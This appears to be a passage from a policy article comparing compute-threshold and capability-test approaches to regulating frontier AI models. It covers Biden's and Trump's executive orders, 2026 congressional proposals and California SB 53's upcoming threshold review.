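This approach comes closer to measuring danger. It would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that could break into well-defended networks, but not a harmless model trained with 10^27. It needs no special rules for distillation or better algorithms, because it applies however the developer produced the ability.

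The order's drawbacks are mostly practical. As with any capability test, a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will count, and the government gets no automatic notice of a large run. Secret tests are harder to prepare for or cheat on, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply them consistently. The order's focus on cyber operations leaves biological weapons and loss of control to other policies. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline. In that respect the order is closer to the commitments companies made at the White House in July 2023 than to Biden's reporting requirement.

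A compute threshold and a capability test could work together, but neither order combined them. Biden's order required advance notice but gave the government no power to make companies submit to testing. Trump's order includes testing but doesn't require advance notice.

Congress spent much of 2026 considering proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and a bill drafted by Anthropic that leaked in October. None had become law by early December. The level of any compute threshold was still in dispute, and in October David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had chosen as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, objected to setting it at 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that low would cover models no larger than those of early 2023 and training runs costing about $20 million. Covering such models matters more if a rule could delay their release than if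 it only requires a report.

The lack of a federal statute matters for California's first review of its threshold, due on January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider federal thresholds and, as far as the act's purposes allow, to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation. When Wiener first used 10^26, there was a federal definition to match. California also asks the department to look for a definition that, among other things, developers can apply before training and the public can verify. The current federal definition meets neither criterion because it relies on classified tests of finished models.
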